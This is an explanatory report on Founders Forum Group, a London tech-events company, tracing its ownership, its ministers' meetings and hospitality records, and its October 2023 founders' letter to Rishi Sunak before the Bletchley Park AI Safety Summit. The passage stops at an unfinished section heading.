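# Founders Forum Group, UK government technology policy and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

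## What Founders Forum Group is and how its events work

Founders Forum Group is a London company that runs invitation-only events for technology founders and the investors, executives and politicians who want to meet them. It also co-organises London Tech Week, an annual industry festival, and owns Tech Nation, a support network for UK technology companies. In late October 2023, days before the UK government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the group organised an open letter from 30 founders to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Senior politicians from both main parties have spoken at its events. It is much easier to establish who attends these events than whether any of this has changed government policy on AI, partly because of the kind of company the group is and what happens at its events.

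### Founders, owners and businesses

Brent Hoberman and Jonathan Goodwin started Founders Forum in 2005. Hoberman had co-founded the travel website lastminute.com in 1998 and sold it in 2005, while Goodwin came from finance and media. According to the company's history, *Our Story*, the first event brought 50 people together in London, where founders met investors, chief executives and "government leaders".

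Some sources give other founding dates. Flashes & Flames' *Informa boosts Tech Week* (2019) gives 2006, and City AM's *Publishing and events firm Informa buys stake in Founders Forum* (2019) gives 2011. The 2011 date probably comes from company paperwork, since Endole's business directory entry, *Founders Forum Group*, lists 22 December 2011 as the incorporation date of Founders Forum LLP, the partnership that operates the group. A London Business School profile of Hoberman and another City AM article, *Brent Hoberman launches PR agency for founders of fast growing start ups*, both give 2005. That is the best-supported date, though the sources for it probably all rely on the founders' own account.

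Hoberman is now executive chair and Goodwin sits on the board. Carolyn Dawson, the chief executive, oversees all the events and businesses. She came from Informa, a large listed publisher and exhibitions organiser, where she oversaw its joint venture with Founders Forum, according to London Tech Week's *Carolyn Dawson*. In City AM's interview *Carolyn Dawson*, she said that part of what drew her to the technology business was the sense that "decisions being made in rooms you were curating actually mattered". She seems to have been referring to her earlier conference work, but the description also fits her present job.

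Informa also owns a minority stake in Founders Forum, which it bought in 2019 when the two companies set up the joint venture to expand London Tech Week. Matthieu Comard, one of Informa's managing directors, sits on the group's board. Informa appears to be the senior partner in the joint venture. Menna, a website that compiles company records, lists only one current controlling party for the venture's company, an Informa subsidiary registered in July 2024. The invitation-only events have a separate partnership, whose current members are Hoberman and Founders Forum LLP, according to Companies House's *FOUNDERS FORUM EVENTS LLP*. SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, was a third member for eleven weeks and left on 12 March 2023, two days after regulators closed the bank.

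The group has built several businesses that sell to the people who attend its events. London Tech Week's *Brent Hoberman* lists an executive search firm (Founders Keepers), a law firm (Founders Law), a creative agency (Founders Makers) and a network of free coding schools (01 Founders). The group also started Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs have so far promised $10 billion to charity, of which $1 billion has moved. It started a consultancy, Founders Intelligence, which Accenture later bought, and has invested in a public relations agency for founders. A guest at one of its dinners can go on to hire the group's lawyers, headhunters and publicists. The politicians who attend therefore help make a commercial network worth joining, whatever else they are there for.

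### Hoberman's other ventures

Two other businesses often mentioned alongside the group, firstminute capital and Founders Factory, are separate from it. firstminute capital is a $500 million seed fund, which buys stakes in very young companies. It has invested in more than 200 start-ups, including the self-driving car company Wayve, according to Founders Forum's *Brent Hoberman*. Founders Factory builds new companies and runs accelerators, which are short programmes that give start-ups money and advice.

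The three organisations are more separate on paper than in who runs them. Osborne Clarke, a law firm that advised Founders Factory on an investment, says Hoberman, Henry Lane Fox and "the team from Founders Forum" launched the company. Lane Fox is chief executive of Founders Factory, a board member of the group (which also calls him a co-founder) and a partner at the fund firstminute capital. *Brent Hoberman*, a page on the fund's website, gives Hoberman a single title, co-founder and managing partner, for all three organisations.

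If Hoberman asks a minister for quicker visas or lighter rules on AI, he may be passing on what founders tell him at events, but he is also an investor whose companies would find it easier to hire and cheaper to comply. He chairs the group that owns Tech Nation, which has an official role in visas, and co-chairs Enterprise Britain, a campaign by business people for what they see as a better future for the country. He is also an ambassador for the private-sector council of the GREAT campaign, the government's effort to promote Britain abroad.

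Hoberman's published biographies list nearly all of this. His advice may still be sound, since somebody with stakes in 200 start-ups will know things about hiring that a civil servant doesn't. But founders and their investors don't want exactly the same things, and when a newspaper quotes "the co-founder of Founders Forum", readers can't tell whether he is speaking as a founder or as an investor. His roles also overlap at the group's events. Alex Kendall of Wayve, a company Hoberman's fund has invested in, spoke at the main annual event in 2024.

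### The annual gathering

Founders Forum Global takes place each June in London and the English countryside, in the same week as London Tech Week. It opens with a gala dinner in central London. The chairs and chief executives of large listed companies have their own session, where Rachel Reeves has appeared as Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK finance minister). An evening of drinks and talks precedes the main day, which mixes panels, interviews and small "brainstorm" sessions. Founders Forum says its ethos is that everyone attending could be a keynote speaker.

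Guests attend by invitation. Founders Forum's *Flagship Forums* set out the criteria around the time of the 2024 event. An established founder needed a company at "Series B" or later, meaning after several rounds of investment, that had raised at least £50 million or was worth more than £500 million. A smaller group of "rising stars" could attend after raising about £1 million. Investors had to be partners at successful funds or angel investors (people who put their own money into start-ups) with a record of investing early in "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. Chief executives came mostly from the largest British and American companies. Politicians, officials, heads of state and members of the Royal Household shared a category with academics and "thought leaders".

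For its 2025 event, Founders Forum reports 450 entrepreneurs, including 300 founders of unicorns, along with 125 chief executives and 100 venture capital firms. These are promotional figures, and the first three appear unchanged on the page advertising the 2027 event. They still give a fair idea of whom a minister meets there, namely people whose companies have already done well and people with money to invest in new ones. Employees, customers and critics of the industry have no category of their own, though some may be counted as thought leaders.

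Corporate partners pay for at least part of the event. In 2019 Flashes & Flames named HSBC, Sky, British Airways and the private-jet company NetJets as funding partners. The 2026 partners included Google, Meta, Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the London Stock Exchange. They also included two foreign government bodies, Dubai's Department of Economy and Tourism and Singapore's Economic Development Board, which both exist partly to attract companies like those attending. The group's event pages don't list ticket prices or partnership fees, so how much of the money comes from guests and how much from sponsors is unknown.

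Ministers have accepted hospitality from the group. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Ministers' Hospitality* (2025) lists accommodation and refreshments worth £436 that Peter Kyle, then the cabinet minister responsible for AI, received from the group on 11 June 2025. It was the most expensive item in the department's return for that month. Baroness Gustafsson, a business minister, had attended the gala dinner the night before, at a declared value of £49 in the Department for Business & Trade's *Ministers' Hospitality* (2025). Before entering government she ran the cybersecurity company Darktrace, and the group had published an article with her in that role. Louis Taylor of the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender, accepted £100 of hospitality on 12 June. The British Business Bank's *Gifts and Hospitality Register for Board and Senior Leadership Team Members* gives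 the reason as a "networking opportunity".

A year later Kyle, who had by then moved to the business department, received a Founders Forum gift bag worth £330. The Department for Business & Trade's *Ministers' Gifts* (2026) lists it as a gift he gave, which must be an error because the same line records that the department kept the bag. The sums are small, and a £49 dinner does not show that anyone bought a policy. The entries are useful mainly because they show that a named minister attended a private event on a particular day.

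Only some of what people say at the events is public. The group's event pages state no rule about quoting other guests. Some main-stage sessions are on the record, because journalists conduct them and the group publishes them afterwards. Founders Forum's *Founders Insights* includes sessions with Kyle from 2025 and with Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, from 2023. There is no comparable public record of the dinners and brainstorms. Privacy is part of the appeal, and the group advertises it by quoting a guest's praise for the "open, candid conversations".

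Government departments sometimes publish speeches themselves. One example is *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026), which Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave at the London AI Hub in February 2026. He began by thanking Tech Nation and two other organisations. This was an evening event, months away from the June gathering, so "Founders Forum" in an official title can refer to almost any event the group is involved in.

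Narayan said he had come because he had news for founders and wanted to deliver it "at the heart of Britain's AI community". He announced that Fractile, a British AI chip start-up, would invest £100 million in its UK operations, and he praised several entrepreneurs by name. Ministers get a friendly audience and a good backdrop for announcements. They can also speak to people who could move their companies to Dubai or Singapore. The agencies that would like them to move there sponsor the June event.

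Founders' reasons for attending are more directly commercial. One guest at the group's Asian event reports closing a deal there. But for a founder with a complaint about tax or visas, a few minutes with the responsible minister may be as useful as meeting an investor, and much easier to arrange at an event than through the minister's office. The group encourages such contact, and after the 2024 election it published an article on why founders should engage with the new government.

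### Politicians at the events before 2022

The group's connection with government predates the current interest in AI. In March 2016 it launched Founders of the Future, a programme for young entrepreneurs, at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office (Kai, 2019, *Founders Forum partners with Informa Tech*). The following year it held its gala dinner at Kensington Palace. The Evening Standard (2017) reported that Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, attended.

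The fullest account of an early gathering is *Freedom day is here and I'm having fun*, a social diary in The Jewish Chronicle by Jonathan Shalit, who chairs the talent agency InterTalent and attended the June 2021 event. Sunak, then Chancellor, opened the event over breakfast at Kensington Palace. At Soho Farmhouse, a members' club in rural Oxfordshire, Shalit chatted to the former prime minister David Cameron and his former chancellor, George Osborne. Gentleman's Journal's *The Diary* reports that Cameron also spoke at a side event there, apparently that summer, whose sponsors included the car maker Bentley.

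Sunak already knew the group well enough to open its conference sixteen months before he became prime minister. Shalit doesn't report what Sunak said or whether anyone asked him for anything.

### Departments and prime ministers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has been responsible for AI policy since February 2023. The Home Office controls immigration, including who gets a visa and on what terms. The Department for Business and Trade deals with investment and companies generally. It matters here partly because of Peter Kyle, who ran DSIT from 5 July 2024 until 5 September 2025 and then moved to business and trade, according to London Tech Week's *Peter Kyle MP*. The prime minister has changed twice. Sunak, a Conservative, lost the general election of July 2024 to Labour's Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham, also Labour, had replaced Starmer by 23 September 2026, when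 *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported Burnham's first speech to the United Nations General Assembly. In it, Burnham argued that elected governments should take the biggest decisions on AI and called for a single set of global standards.

### Access and influence

Somebody has access if ministers or officials hear what they have to say, and influence if a policy turns out differently because of them. People who write about lobbying often treat access as influence, and this mistake is especially easy to make about a company whose business is introductions.

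DSIT publishes its ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter. Departments also publish gifts and hospitality, and the *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality* (2025) covers gifts worth more than £140. Each entry in the meetings return gives the minister, the date, the organisation and a stated purpose. DSIT (2025) records that Kyle met the software company Oracle on 1 April 2025 to discuss its paper on digital technology in the health service. This entry shows that Oracle got a hearing on a particular subject, but not what Kyle thought of the paper.

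The record also has gaps, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nobody talked. Ministers declare only hospitality they receive as ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2025), a copy of a parliamentary answer, confirms that they generally need not declare what they accept in a political or social setting. Opposition politicians don't appear in these returns, so when Reeves spoke at the group's 2023 event, a year before she became Chancellor, no department had reason to list it.

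Timing alone can't show that founders influenced a policy. If founders ask for a faster visa in October and the government announces one in March, the founders may have caused it. Officials may equally have been planning it since the summer, or heard the same request from a dozen trade bodies. It would help to compare a draft from before the request with the final version, or to read internal emails and minutes, which people can ask for under freedom of information law. A government consultation response that credits the change to a particular submission would also help.

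Testimony from the group and from ministers about its influence is useful, but both have reason to overstate it, because it makes the group look powerful and the minister look like a good listener. Hoberman's biographies describe him as an adviser to four prime ministers, but they don't name the four or mention any advice that one of them took, so the description is evidence only that he had access to them.

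## Ministers' diaries and speeches under Sunak and Starmer

DSIT's meetings returns are the best evidence of how often ministers saw the group. They show fairly regular contact, mostly with junior ministers and mostly about subjects other than AI. Founders Forum appears in them at least 13 times between April 2023 and December 2025, five times under Sunak and eight under Starmer. Two of those meetings took place in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit. The table gives the other eleven.

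| Date | Minister | Others listed | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | George Freeman | Investors and banks | The Global Investment Summit |
| 17 January 2024 | Saqib Bhatti | None | Priorities for the technology sector, London Tech Week, problems facing growing companies |
| 30 January 2024 | Andrew Griffith | None | Support for university spin-outs, attendance at Founders Forum |
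| 21 October 2024 | Peter Kyle | More than 20 organisations | Technology in Birmingham and regional growth |
| 31 October 2024 | Maggie Jones | None | The budget |
| 26 November 2024 | Maggie Jones | None | Growth of the technology sector |
| 3 March 2025 | Patrick Vallance | None | The group's work and how government could work with it |
| 11 June 2025 | Maggie Jones | None | The spending review |
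| 23 June 2025 | Maggie Jones | None | The industrial strategy |
| 12 November 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | None | The UK's technology and AI ecosystem |
| 3 December 2025 | Liz Lloyd | 18 organisations | Digital Skills Council |

### What the meetings were about

The April 2023 entry may describe a single guest. DSIT (2023) lists "Founders Factory, Founders Forum and firstminute capital" together, which closely matches the joint job title Hoberman uses on his fund's website. Freeman, then the science minister, was talking to venture capitalists about the Global Investment Summit, a government conference for investors. If the guest was Hoberman, he was there at least partly as an investor.

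Both meetings in January 2024 were partly about events. Bhatti, the technology minister, discussed London Tech Week with the group. DSIT (2024) shows that he had met the festival's "ambassadors" a week earlier and that he discussed it with London and Partners, the capital's promotional agency, the day after meeting the group. Griffith, who had taken over from Freeman, discussed "founders forum attendance", presumably meaning his own. An events company wants ministers to appear at its events, which gives it a practical reason to meet them that most lobbyists don't have.

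Under Starmer, three of the four meetings with Jones, a junior minister, came just after government announcements. She discussed the budget on 31 October 2024, the day after Reeves delivered it, and DSIT (2025) lists five other organisations that she spoke to about it that day. In June 2025 she discussed the spending review and then the industrial strategy, each on the day the government published it. These look like calls to hear reactions. The group could still have affected how the government carried out its plans, but the government had already published the main decisions.

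Two other meetings in late 2024 took place at an earlier stage of policymaking. On 25 November, Jones met Tech Nation and about 20 companies to gather ideas for the industrial strategy, seven months before the government published it. On 10 December, Kyle held a roundtable on "opportunities for AI growth" with eleven people, including Hoberman, Dawson, Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and Angie Ma, who co-founded the British AI company Faculty. Neither meeting is among the 13, because DSIT listed Tech Nation under its own name and listed Hoberman and Dawson without an employer.

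The December roundtable is the most senior discussion of AI policy that these returns show the group's leaders attending. It came five weeks before the government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build computing capacity and spread the use of AI. Much of the plan was probably settled by December, since Kyle had been discussing it with Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave since August, according to DSIT. The return doesn't record who convened the roundtable or what Hoberman and Dawson said there.

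Only three of the 13 entries that name Founders Forum mention AI in the stated purpose: the two from October 2023 and the meeting with Narayan. None mentions AI safety. Ministers in both governments mostly treated the group as a contact on start-ups and growth.

Its place on the Digital Skills Council is a different kind of access, because the council meets repeatedly to advise on training. DSIT (2026) lists "Founder Forum Group" at the council's fourth meeting, alongside Google, Cisco and several training organisations. Founders Forum Group may well have attended earlier meetings, but when Jones met the council in March 2025, DSIT named only the council, not the attendees.

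### How the access compares

Thirteen entries in 33 months is a moderate number. Over the same period techUK, the main trade association for technology companies, appears more than 50 times. Startup Coalition, a campaign group for start-ups formerly called Coadec, appears 27 times. Anthropic and OpenAI appear 15 times each, and Entrepreneur First, which backs people before they have founded anything, appears three times. These figures count entries, so a roundtable with two ministers counts twice. They also depend on spelling, and one of Anthropic's entries is misspelled "Anthopi".

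The totals slightly understate the group's access to ministers compared with that of trade bodies, which attend many large roundtables on subjects such as telephone networks and copyright. The group appears alone in eight entries, which is a lot for an events company, and Startup Coalition appears alone in eleven. Ministers seem to have treated the group much as they treat a trade association, although its guests don't elect it to represent them and it has businesses of its own to promote.

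The AI companies met more senior ministers than Founders Forum did. In 24 of the 30 entries for Anthropic and OpenAI, the minister was the secretary of state, who runs the department and sits in cabinet. Founders Forum has one such entry, the Birmingham roundtable with Kyle, or two if the December roundtable is counted. OpenAI also met Sunak, then prime minister, on 8 April 2024 to discuss AI safety, as *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024) records. Sunak saw the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz the same day.

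Founders Forum Group's absence from particular meetings is perhaps more telling than the totals. techUK and Startup Coalition attended a Treasury breakfast on AI and technology in July 2024, but the group did not. On 9 January 2025, four days before the action plan's launch, the AI minister Feryal Clark spoke about the plan to both organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the social effects of AI) and several others. DSIT (2025) lists no such call with Founders Forum. According to DSIT (2025), Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle in September 2025, made an introductory call to Startup Coalition within days of her appointment. She called it again on the day of the November budget. Neither round of calls included the group.

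When ministers wanted a quick view from start-ups on AI policy, they usually went to someone other than Founders Forum Group. This weakens any claim that the group was the government's main channel to founders. It doesn't rule out personal influence by Hoberman, who could have reached ministers by text message as easily as in a meeting.

The change of government made only a modest difference. The group had five entries in the 15 months to June 2024 and eight in the 18 months after that, while Startup Coalition's entries rose from eight to 19. The group doesn't appear in four of the eleven quarters. One was April to June 2024. London Tech Week took place that quarter, but ministers had largely stopped taking outside meetings by then because of the general election. The last outside meeting in DSIT (2024) is dated 23 May.

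These counts cover only DSIT. Downing Street, the Treasury and the business department publish their own returns, so the group's total contact with ministers may have been higher.

### What the returns leave out

The description "the UK's Tech and AI ecosystem" could cover a request for lighter regulation, a complaint about visas or a discussion of speakers for the next event. The return also doesn't show who asked for the meeting.

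The returns also miss most conversations with people who work for ministers. Senior officials have separate returns. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, searched those for the first three months of 2024 and found that companies including Google, Meta, Tencent and OpenAI had met senior DSIT staff. Special advisers, the political appointees who often know a minister's thinking best, disclose much less. Their DSIT return covers gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, so its list of meetings omits those with founders. As with hospitality, party-political contacts also fall outside the system.

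Event appearances are a large gap in the meetings returns in this case. On 11 June 2025, the day Kyle accepted accommodation from the group during its annual gathering, DSIT recorded him discussing the spending review with the Confederation of British Industry and five scientific and academic bodies. It recorded no meeting between him and Founders Forum, although the group published a session with him from that year. Similarly, when Jonathan Berry, then the AI minister, held three roundtables on AI at London Tech Week in 2023, DSIT listed the participants but did not mention the companies that run the festival. Because the group's business is events, the meetings return may miss its most important contact with ministers.

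In the return for January to March 2024, many of the purposes of Griffith's meetings are listed against the wrong organisations. A meeting with the satellite company Eutelsat and one of its investors is listed as being about animal testing, and one with the agricultural company Syngenta as being about space policy. This is probably a spreadsheet error, as two descriptions from a visit to Nottingham in early February seem to have taken up rows of their own and pushed every later purpose down two rows. The Founders Forum entry comes before the error and looks correct.

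The error does affect another entry. On 28 February 2024 Griffith met "Founder Keepers", which is probably Founders Keepers, the group's executive search firm. The purpose printed beside it is a roundtable on investment in science, which fits the venture capital firms two rows above. Moving the purposes back up two rows gives this meeting the purpose "To discuss UK innovation". If this reading is right, the group had one more private meeting with a science minister than a search for its name would find, though the stated purpose is vague.

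DSIT corrects some of these errors. In August 2025 it changed the recorded date of one of Vallance's meetings from 1 April to 31 March (DSIT, 2025). But the return for the last quarter of 2024 still lists two meetings under October 2025, so they will appear in the wrong year if the data is sorted by date.

### Speeches at London Tech Week

Sunak spoke at London Tech Week in June 2023, and Starmer spoke there in June 2025 and June 2026. Founders Forum Group has co-organised the festival with Informa since 2019, but the speeches are weak evidence of a special relationship. London Tech Week is the British technology industry's biggest event of the year, and the government uses it to attract foreign investment, so a prime minister would have reason to attend whoever ran it.

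Sunak spoke at a trade festival on 12 June 2023, days after announcing the AI Safety Summit. He said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. This was unusual for such an event, where audiences mostly expect to hear about tax and investment, though he also promised to help companies grow. The next day he hosted an official reception for American and Asia-Pacific investors.

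Two years later Starmer shared the stage with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and talked mainly about growth. He promised £1 billion to increase the country's AI computing capacity twentyfold and a programme with large technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI. He wanted Britain to make AI as well as use it. He discussed risk mostly as a worry about jobs and public trust.

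### Narayan's speech in February 2026

Narayan's speech on 10 February 2026, three months after his meeting with the group, is the fullest statement of the Starmer government's AI policy to the group's own audience. Besides Fractile's investment, he announced £27 million for TechLocal, a scheme for technology training and job placements around the country, and a public dashboard to track progress on the action plan. He also said that the programme to train workers in AI now aimed to reach 10 million people by 2030, up from the 7.5 million that DSIT had still been using in November.

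Much of the rest restated existing policy. Narayan listed faster visas for AI specialists, more than £1 billion of publicly funded computing for start-ups and researchers, and a Sovereign AI unit with £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups. He also promised to spend £100 million on new kinds of chip through an "advance market commitment", in which the government agrees to buy a product before it is ready. This gives a young company a customer it can show to investors. A company like Fractile might benefit.

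For founders, this was a list of ways the state might fund them, buy from them or help them hire. Safety came up mainly when Narayan praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, for making its testing tools open source. He also complained about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, "stripping human dignity", and asked whether people or technology would be in control. But his answer was largely that Britain should own more of the technology.

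Sunak had asked a similar audience to see safety as something Britain could lead in, while Starmer and Narayan offered their audiences computing power, customers and capital. The contrast is real but slightly smaller than it appears from the speeches, because Sunak was promoting a summit and Narayan, a junior minister, was speaking to founders.

The same change appears in meetings unrelated to the group. The stated purpose was AI safety when Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, met Anthropic in March 2024, and the AI Opportunities Action Plan when Kyle met the company in January 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Narayan had 14 meetings about AI infrastructure and three about AI safety. Founders probably welcomed the change, but it affected the whole department, so the speeches can't show that founders caused it.

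### Downing Street, Chequers and other ways to meet founders

Downing Street also held a reception for people in British AI on 4 February 2025, to follow up the launch of the action plan. Kyle's entry for it reads only "AI Event" and lists no guests, so it is unclear whether Hoberman attended. In June 2025, the month of London Tech Week, Starmer hosted technology executives and investors at Chequers, the prime minister's country house.

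Ministers also had plenty of more ordinary ways to meet founders and their companies. Kyle met the founders of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia together in February 2025, and two months later he met Wayve, in which Hoberman's fund has a stake. Narayan had breakfast with a group of British founders in October 2025.

Fractile is the clearest example. Narayan met the company on 7 October and 13 November 2025 to discuss AI infrastructure, before he announced its investment in February. The group supplied the audience for that announcement, but without it he would probably have had the same news to announce elsewhere.

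### Contact under Burnham

There is no known record of a meeting between the group and Burnham or one of his ministers. This is weak evidence that none took place, because DSIT publishes its returns about three months after each quarter ends, and often later. The newest return on the DSIT page of the government's open-data site, dated 3 July 2026, covers January to March, when Starmer was still prime minister. If DSIT follows last year's timetable, the return for July to September 2026 will appear in mid-December.

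## The founders' letter and the Bletchley Park summit

The group's most active known fortnight in AI policy began on 18 October 2023, when Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, met Founders Forum, Hoberman's fund firstminute capital and 22 other organisations, most of them AI companies. Ten days later the group sent Sunak the October 2023 letter. By then the government had settled most of the AI Safety Summit's agenda, and the letter mostly covered other subjects.

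| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | The government publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 16 October | The government publishes the summit programme |
| 17 October | Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, joins a techUK and DSIT roundtable on frontier AI safety |
| 18 October | Scully meets Founders Forum, firstminute capital and AI companies |
| 25 October | Donelan meets investors with Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit |
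| 26 October | Scully meets 28 organisations, including Founders Forum |
| 28 October | The group sends the letter to Sunak, and publishes it the next day |
| 30 October | Unions and civil society groups publish a letter of protest |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

### Who met Scully and who signed

DSIT (2024) gives the purpose of the 18 October meeting only as "To discuss AI policy". Founders Forum Group's *UK's Top AI Founders Recommend 4 Impactful Actions for Government* (2023) lists 30 signatories to the letter. Fifteen of them came from organisations at the meeting, including Angie Ma of Faculty, Ben Fielding of Gensyn and William Tunstall-Pedoe of Unlikely AI. Seven of the 22 organisations that met Scully alongside the group and Hoberman's fund had no signatories, among them Synthesia and PhysicsX.

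DSIT lists only organisations, so the overlap doesn't prove that the signatories attended, but the order of the entry suggests that most of the 15 did. The names under the letter run alphabetically by first name, and 14 of the 15 organisations appear in DSIT's entry in the same sequence, which would be a strange coincidence unless DSIT was copying from a guest list sorted by first name. The exception is Stability AI, which comes too early in the entry for its founder, Emad Mostaque, so a colleague probably went instead.

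The letter Sunak received may have had fewer than 30 names. BusinessCloud printed it that week with 21 names, and Tech Nation has a copy with 25. On 30 October UKTN's *Founders call on Sunak to embrace AI in public sector* (2023) also put the number of start-ups at 25. The group last updated its own page in April 2024, so it could have added people after the summit. About half the names in every version come from the Scully meeting, so probably either the letter grew out of that meeting or the group used the meeting to recruit signatories for a letter it was already drafting.

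The meeting on 26 October had a much more mixed group of 28 guests. Besides Founders Forum, they included the supermarket chain Morrisons, Santander, Mastercard and the record industry's trade body. None of the signatories' companies attended.

### What the founders asked for

The founders wanted government departments to buy AI from British start-ups, with new money and simpler procurement for low-risk uses. They preferred contracts to grants because a start-up with a contract learns what its users need and can show the contract to investors. They also thought officials who had used AI would regulate it better. Their examples included sorting planning applications by their chance of approval, paying suppliers as soon as an invoice arrives, and automatically approving simple benefit claims. A department could first run a pilot alongside its existing process to see whether the AI saved money.

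They also wrote that humans should always be in control, which is hard to square with automatic approval of benefits. (A wrongly approved claim does at least hurt the claimant less than a wrongly refused one.)

The founders asked the government to turn data held by the NHS, the BBC and Companies House into curated datasets for training AI. They feared that the data would gradually lose its value if the government waited. They cited open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies, as a precedent. Only British companies and universities would get access, the data would stay in the country, and users would have to make their results open source, free for anyone to use and adapt. The public would also share in the value. This is the most public-spirited part of the letter and the least worked out, since the founders didn't explain how a company would make money from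 results it had to give away.

The founders' request on regulation mostly endorsed existing policy. The government's AI white paper of March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority. The founders asked the government to train those regulators, partly by giving them experience of AI projects, and to judge AI by its effects in particular uses. They also wanted start-ups to have a "significant voice" in any new rules, arguing that regulation creates fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily.

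The remaining request, for start-up support, covered tax incentives, grants, computing power, open-source AI, keeping leading academics in Britain, AI in the school curriculum and a more flexible visa system.

### Whether the founders informed the agenda

The founders wrote very little about risk in their letter. They acknowledged that there were risks, "which are the subject of your summit", then turned to what AI could do for health and education. They mentioned frontier AI once, to argue that it would probably end up in a wide range of ordinary products, as narrower AI had, so regulators should concentrate on how people use it. The summit was based on nearly the opposite premise, that some models might be dangerous in themselves, whatever product they ended up in. The founders asked for investment in safety research as part of their case for open-source AI, but they didn't ask for tests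 of new models before release.

Yet the group's page says the founders joined Scully and Hoberman "to inform" the summit's agenda. The dates suggest that they did not help to set it. The UK government had announced the objectives six weeks before the meeting. Two days before the meeting, it published *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), which set out the first day's roundtables. These covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control and harm to society, and then what developers, governments and scientists should do. The programme also already included open-source AI. The plan for the second day was vague enough that someone could still have influenced it, but that day's outcomes did not resemble the founders' requests.

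The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the government consulted the founders. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) lists "the Founders Forum" as one of six partners in its consultation, alongside techUK, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution. Several views in the summary resemble the founders' own. Some participants thought that using AI more in the public sector would build trust, that developers might train language models on government data, or that complex rules would favour technology giants over start-ups.

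The government did not attribute these views to anyone. It drew on 24 events and warned that some views might have come from a single participant, so they could easily belong to techUK's members or to academics. Other official accounts also leave the group out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) lists four official events before the summit, run with all the partners except Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution, and its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) credits the same four hosts. Founders Forum seems to have been a real but minor partner.

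### The summit and its guests

About 150 people attended over the two days. Clifford, who ran Entrepreneur First, described the results to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on what frontier AI is and its risks. They had also agreed to support a scientific report on the subject, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. South Korea and France would hold further summits.

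Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to do such testing. None of the agreements was binding, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford had written a month earlier that many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but that the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". He presented an invitation as a form of scrutiny, since these were the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

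He gave MPs a more exact account of the second day. The organisers invited seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They added Mistral, a French company, because it favoured open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. (Clifford has since taken a senior role at Anthropic, one of the nine. Onwurah, who now chairs the committee, has asked the government how it assessed the conflict of interest with his chairmanship of a public research agency. It is hard to imagine a list of frontier developers in 2023 without Anthropic on it.)

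The organisers applied the rule more loosely on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 40 industry organisations, including Darktrace and the defence start-up Helsing. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half were American and that the start-ups tended to be older and larger. techUK attended, but Founders Forum Group did not. Faculty and Stability AI are the only signatories' companies on the list, and the group probably didn't secure either invitation. Both companies had attended the techUK roundtable the day before Scully's meeting, and UKTN had reported on 4 October that Stability AI was a rumoured guest.

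### Other ways to be heard

Some signatories also had direct access to the minister for AI, Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose). He discussed the summit with Unlikely AI and Mind Foundry on 24 October and with Builder.ai two days later. Leaders of all three companies signed the letter, though only Unlikely AI had been at Scully's meeting. Berry held about two dozen such talks separately with organisations ranging from xAI and Palantir to the consumer group Which? in the last ten days or so before the summit. The talks came too late to change the programme, and they don't suggest that a founder needed Founders Forum Group to get a hearing.

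The techUK roundtable on 17 October was much larger than the group's meeting and closer to the summit's subject. About 130 organisations attended, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google, as did Donelan herself. Her roundtable with Clifford on 25 October was for investors such as General Catalyst, LocalGlobe and Seedcamp. DSIT does not list Hoberman's fund, firstminute capital, among the attendees, so the fund was at the founders' meeting but apparently not at this one.

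The AI Fringe was a week of public talks and workshops from 30 October to 3 November. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce and AI Safety Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as separate from but complementary to the official summit. Donelan took part on the opening day. She also spoke at a reception at Google DeepMind's offices that week, according to a participant's diary from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

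After the summit closed, Sunak held a conversation with Musk, which Musk planned to stream, according to The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). PoliticsHome quoted AI experts who called the idea "undemocratic" and "depressing". The group's page about the letter mentions neither the Fringe nor the Musk event, and DSIT's entry for Donelan's appearance at the Fringe doesn't name the group, so these records don't tie the group to either event.

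### Complaints from outside the summit

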